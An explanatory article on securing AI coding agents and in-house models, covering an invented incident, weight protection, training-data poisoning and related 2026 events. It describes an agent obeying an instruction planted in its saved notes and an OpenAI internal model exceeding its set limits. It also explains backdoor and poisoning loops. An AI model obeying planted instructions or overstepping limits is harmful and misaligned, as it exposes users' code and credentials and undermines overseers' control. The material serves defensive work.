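Agent logs can capture customer data and passwords that developers paste into prompts, as well as remarks about colleagues that they would never put in a commit message. Logged tool results can contain private source code and keys, which makes the log store a target for thieves. The logs can also become a way to monitor staff. OpenAI uses its own logs to study adoption and see which tools people use, which is reasonable, but staff who think a manager is reading the logs may start to avoid the approved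 agent.

A reasonable compromise is to remove recognisable keys from prompts before storing them, give only the security team access to the full text, record each time somebody opens it, and delete it after a fixed period. The company can keep records of commands, approvals and network decisions for longer. With a 90-day limit, however, the prompts from an incident like the one in January would have been gone by August. Keeping prompts for a year is probably justified for agents that can publish releases or change production systems, provided the company tells its developers.

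### Responding to an incident

In this invented case, the agent read the customer's report at 10:12 on a Tuesday. A colleague approved the agent's parser fix without comment at 11:05, and the company released it at noon as version 4.2.1. At 13:20, the developer asked the agent to reword an error message. The agent tried to contact an unapproved address, the proxy blocked it, and the endpoint software raised an alert. By 13:28, the security engineer on call could see from the logs that the developer's request had nothing to do with that address, and that the session had loaded a note the agent had saved that morning.

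1. **Stop the agent, 13:30.** The engineer ends the session, disables the agent for that repository, suspends its pipeline jobs and freezes releases. The laptop stays on, because shutting it down could destroy evidence in its memory, but the engineer disconnects it from the network.

2. **Preserve the records, 13:35.** The engineer copies the logs, the session transcripts, the saved notes, the settings and the customer's report as it now stands. Nobody asks the agent to explain itself or tidy up, since it might overwrite evidence and its account might be wrong.

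3. **Revoke credentials and confirm that they no longer work, 13:38.** A second engineer starts this without waiting for the copying to finish, because a thief could use a stolen key at any moment. The engineer revokes every login the agent could have reached since 10:12, including those that do not appear in the log, because a script can read a file without a separate tool call. At 14:05, the engineer tries each old credential and finds that the package registry still accepts one, much as npm did after Cline deleted the wrong token. It belongs to a former employee's account, and the engineer revokes it at 14:12.

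4. **Inspect everything the agent wrote, 14:15.** The team starts with the changes in the log, then compares the laptop with a backup to find files that scripts wrote. Besides the parser fix, they find an unfamiliar package, the saved note and an altered package-installer setting outside the repository. Reverting the commit would have left the note and the setting in place. The package also ran an installation script with the developer's permissions, so the team wipes the laptop once it has a copy of the disk. Three colleagues installed the package after the merge, and the team repeats the first three steps on their machines.

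5. **Check releases, 14:45.** Version 4.2.1 contains the package, so the company withdraws it. An engineer compares the registry's list of published versions with the company's own release records, in case somebody used the surviving token to publish another one. The team then rebuilds the software on a clean machine from the last commit before the merge.

6. **Notify users, 15:20.** The first notice goes out before the replacement is ready. It names version 4.2.1, gives the hours when it was available, tells users to stop running it and replace any passwords it could have read, and states what the company doesn't know yet. At 17:40, the company publishes version 4.2.2 with a fuller account. The new version does not contain the parser fix, so the notice also warns that the original crash is back.

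On Thursday, the company adds the customer's report to its acceptance test and reruns the full test. It restores the agent's access to the repository only after the test passes. The agent then runs with saved notes turned off, and a rule blocks any merge that adds a new package until a named maintainer approves it.

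## Protecting an in-house model before developing it further

A company that runs an in-house model for its own staff may fine-tune the next version on its agents' past work, using the transcripts it keeps for investigating incidents. Anyone who had tampered with that work or with the model would then influence every later session.

### What the company has to protect

| Asset | What somebody who copied it could do | What somebody who changed it could do |
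|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without its safeguards, and perhaps extract private code from it | Add a backdoor |
| Fine-tuning data | Read source code, prompts and customer data | Poison the next version |
| System prompts | Write planted instructions that fit them | Steer every session |
| Shared memory (saved notes that several agents read) | Learn about projects and staff | Pass one planted instruction to many agents |
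| Evaluation results and test cases | See which attacks work | Get an unsafe model approved |
| Logins with access to any of these | Read whatever the login can open | Change those assets and perhaps delete the logs |

A company that only hosts an open model loses little if somebody copies the weights, because anyone can download them. Someone could still tamper with the weights, so the server should check their hash every time it loads them. If the company fine-tunes the model on private code, it also needs to keep the weights secret, because models can reproduce passages they were trained on. Staff who aren't allowed to open a repository should therefore not have access to a model fine-tuned on it.

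The logins in the last row include those of contractors. In April 2026, Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of Salesforce software, relayed a report that members of a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. If the report is right, the group used a restricted model without stealing its weights.

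### How well to guard the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
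| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisation, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 2 is a sensible minimum for an unmodified open model. A model fine-tuned on valuable private code needs level 3, mainly because of the risk from insiders. Levels 4 and 5 concern frontier laboratories, and RAND judged in 2024 that these laboratories could not reach level 5 without government help.

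RAND's most useful advice for a smaller organisation is to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. Copies on researchers' machines and in old backups are easy to overlook. Encrypting the stored file does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the server has to decrypt them first.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, but would need 13 days at one megabit per second, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing.

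Limiting outbound transfer speed is less useful for many in-house models because companies often fine-tune by training an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that works together with a public model. Even at one megabit per second, an attacker could copy out a 200-megabyte adapter in under half an hour. For adapters, strict control over who can read the file matters more than the speed limit.

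RAND also defined its levels before agents could do much of an attacker's work. A budget of $10,000 probably buys a more capable attack now than it did in 2024, so a company that assessed itself then should reassess.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral tested the systems under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and got in through third-party sales, personnel and IT software. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

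Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems but said it never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. The 12-hour figure therefore seems to exclude these failed attempts.

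Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the intrusion was, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). Cathedral wrote in its draft report that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the *Washington Post*. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

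The more important result for weight security is that, by Anthropic's own account, the separation between its business systems and its weights worked. The intruders still read staff discussions about the models, and a real attacker could use such messages to find out who has access to the weights and impersonate a colleague. A company can reduce that risk by never granting access to training systems based on a chat message.

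Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. A company should find out in advance which business tools it can switch off for a week, so that it doesn't have to decide during an attack.

### The arrest of an OpenAI engineer

An insider can obtain confidential information without exploiting a software flaw. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises a US Justice Department press release about an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that the engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September. OpenAI staff found it about two days later. The complaint also describes a second recorder in a bag that the engineer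 had left in another room.

TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Ifeng reported in November that the arrested engineer had pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

Prosecutors say the engineer repeatedly used a workplace productivity tool to ask about building addresses and meeting rooms, including the rooms' capacities and calendars. Each question could be innocent, but the engineer had no authority to enter the room concerned. An internal assistant that searches everything a company has written can make this kind of research much faster. It should answer only from records that the person asking is allowed to open, and the company should log the questions.

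An engineer who legitimately maintains the in-house model's training pipeline could add poisoned examples without breaking into anything. Background checks won't reliably prevent this, so no one person should be able to change the training data, approve the change and start the training run.

### When an agent's work trains its successor

The loop from an agent to its successor usually has four steps.

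1. An agent works on the company's repositories. It reads reports, web pages and test output, and produces code and a transcript.
2. The company selects sessions that seem to have gone well, for example because the tests passed and a reviewer merged the change.
3. It fine-tunes the next model on the selected code and transcripts.
4. The new model works on the same repositories, and its sessions become candidates for the next round.

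The second step is the weak point because a session can look like a success even if the agent obeyed a planted instruction while fixing the bug. The next model then learns from an example in which an agent obeyed an outsider's instruction and its change was merged. Subtle flaws can get through in the same way.

A simple model shows how the problem can build up. Let xₜ be the number of poisoned examples in round t, a the number that outsiders newly introduce in each round, and r the number of new poisoned examples that each old one leads to through the next model's work. Then

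xₜ₊₁ = a + r·xₜ.

If r is below 1, the number approaches a / (1 − r). When a is 20 new examples per round, the number settles at 40 if r is 0.5 and at 200 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the number keeps growing. These values are invented, and r would be hard to measure in practice. But 200 is close to the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and an attacker might need to supply only 20 of the 200 in any one round.

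The company can reduce a by keeping strangers' text out of the training set, and r by checking the agents' own output more strictly. It can also train only on what the agent wrote, so that the model sees tool results as context but does not learn to produce them. This prevents the model from copying an attacker's text directly, but if the agent obeyed that text, the model still learns from what the agent wrote in response.

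### Keeping poison out of the training set

In May 2025, CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. Against poisoning, it mainly recommends tracking where data comes from, verifying that it has not changed, and signing both the original and each revision. For an agent's own work, these recommendations translate into five measures.

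Each training example needs a record of the session, the model version, the repository and commit, the outside material the agent read, and the people who approved the change. The agencies recommend keeping these records in a signed log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. When the security team discovers an incident, it can then find every example from the affected sessions.

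Sessions in which the agent read public issues, unfamiliar repositories or web pages should be quarantined in a separate store. They can enter the training set only after a person or a separate tool has examined them and a waiting period of perhaps 60 days has passed. The wait matters because companies often discover an attack after the session has ended. The new model therefore learns from slightly older work, which seems a minor drawback. Sessions in which the agent resisted an attack are valuable for training, but the company should store them under their own label.

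**Signed datasets.** Once the training set is complete, the company records a hash of every file and signs the list. The training job does not start if a file or the signature does not match. This also protects against an attack the agencies describe on datasets that consist of web addresses, in which an attacker buys an expired address and replaces the page after the dataset's curator has checked it. As with a signed model, a valid signature doesn't prove that the data were harmless.

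Someone other than the person who assembled the dataset should approve and sign it. The approver should also review the scripts that select and filter examples, particularly if an agent wrote them, because changing one line of a filter can admit thousands of bad examples. Agents should have no write access to the approved dataset and no access to the signing key.

The company keeps an earlier model that it trusts so that it has a clean version to return to. It stores the model, with its dataset, settings and test results, where the ordinary training accounts cannot change them. Experiments by Hu and colleagues showed that retraining on clean data is not a reliable substitute for keeping that version. Fine-tuning each successor from the verified base model is also safer than fine-tuning it from the previous successor, whose weights keep the effect of a bad example even after the example is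 removed from the dataset.

For a small company, all of this may take more effort than the fine-tuning is worth. The company can avoid most of the work by training only on code that people wrote and reviewed, or by giving an unmodified model better documentation instead of fine-tuning.

### What OpenAI required before it restored access

A sound dataset does not guarantee that a new model will stay within its limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model exceeded the limits OpenAI had set, in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

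Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model further, partly because the model had become worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole session, since a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

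OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay, which covered only failures it already knew about. It also judged the severity of the misses itself, even though it wanted the model back. Still, the order of events is a good example for other organisations. OpenAI could stop the model before the failures reached customers because few people had access and the company was watching.

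In OpenAI's design, the user decides whether an alarm was false and the session may continue. But that user wants the task finished, so for an in-house model with access to sensitive repositories, a second person should make the decision if the alarm concerns a security limit.

### Conditions for wider access and for a successor

An organisation should set its conditions before it knows the results, because a team that has already booked the computing time will be tempted to lower them.

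| | Before more people or repositories use the model | Before training a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | The security team has closed every serious one | The data team has removed examples from the affected sessions |
| Tests | The model has passed its acceptance test in the planned configuration | The test includes every failure seen in use |
| Monitoring | Staff have practised pausing a session | The monitor detects replayed failures from the current model |
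| Data | New repositories have an owner who agrees to the access | The dataset is signed and its quarantine is over |
| Weights | The hash matches the approved version | An outside tester has checked the storage for the new weights |
| Return | Staff have restored the previous version in a rehearsal | A clean model and its dataset are in separate storage |

Someone outside the team that develops the model should make the decision and have the authority to refuse. If the organisation grants an exception, it should record the reason and an end date.

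Monitored sessions are a better measure of a trial period than days. A company that runs 50 sessions a day completes 700 in 14 days. If the sessions are independent and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. A laboratory that runs 10,000 sessions a day without a failure could rule out rates above roughly 0.002% in the same time. Both figures cover only failures that the monitor can recognise.

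### Anthropic's delay and the White House deadlines

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment as the main reasons, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

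Three days later, the White House set deadlines under an accord it had signed with AI companies in September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to them.

| | Anthropic's measures | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delay one training run, and wait before using new models for capabilities research | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |
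| Timing | At least six weeks, and 14 days for each model | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Anthropic | Six companies |
| Who judges the result | Anthropic | Partly outside auditors |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The measures complement each other, but their deadlines are poorly coordinated. The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and Anthropic could resume pretraining in January before anyone has published those standards. In that case, an auditor could assess the new security only against Anthropic's own standard.

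Some critics consider the delay far too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an early pause in AI research and development, and then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Forecasters at Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

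Amodei considers a six-week pause very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The disagreement depends largely on how soon developers will learn to align much stronger models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is more favourable and points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

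Amodei's essay also proposes legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Large laboratories can pay for auditors and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor can. The objection is stronger against the proposed law than against the training delay, which burdens only Anthropic. It could also apply to the accord if its minimum standards, agreed with six large companies, later became mandatory for smaller ones.
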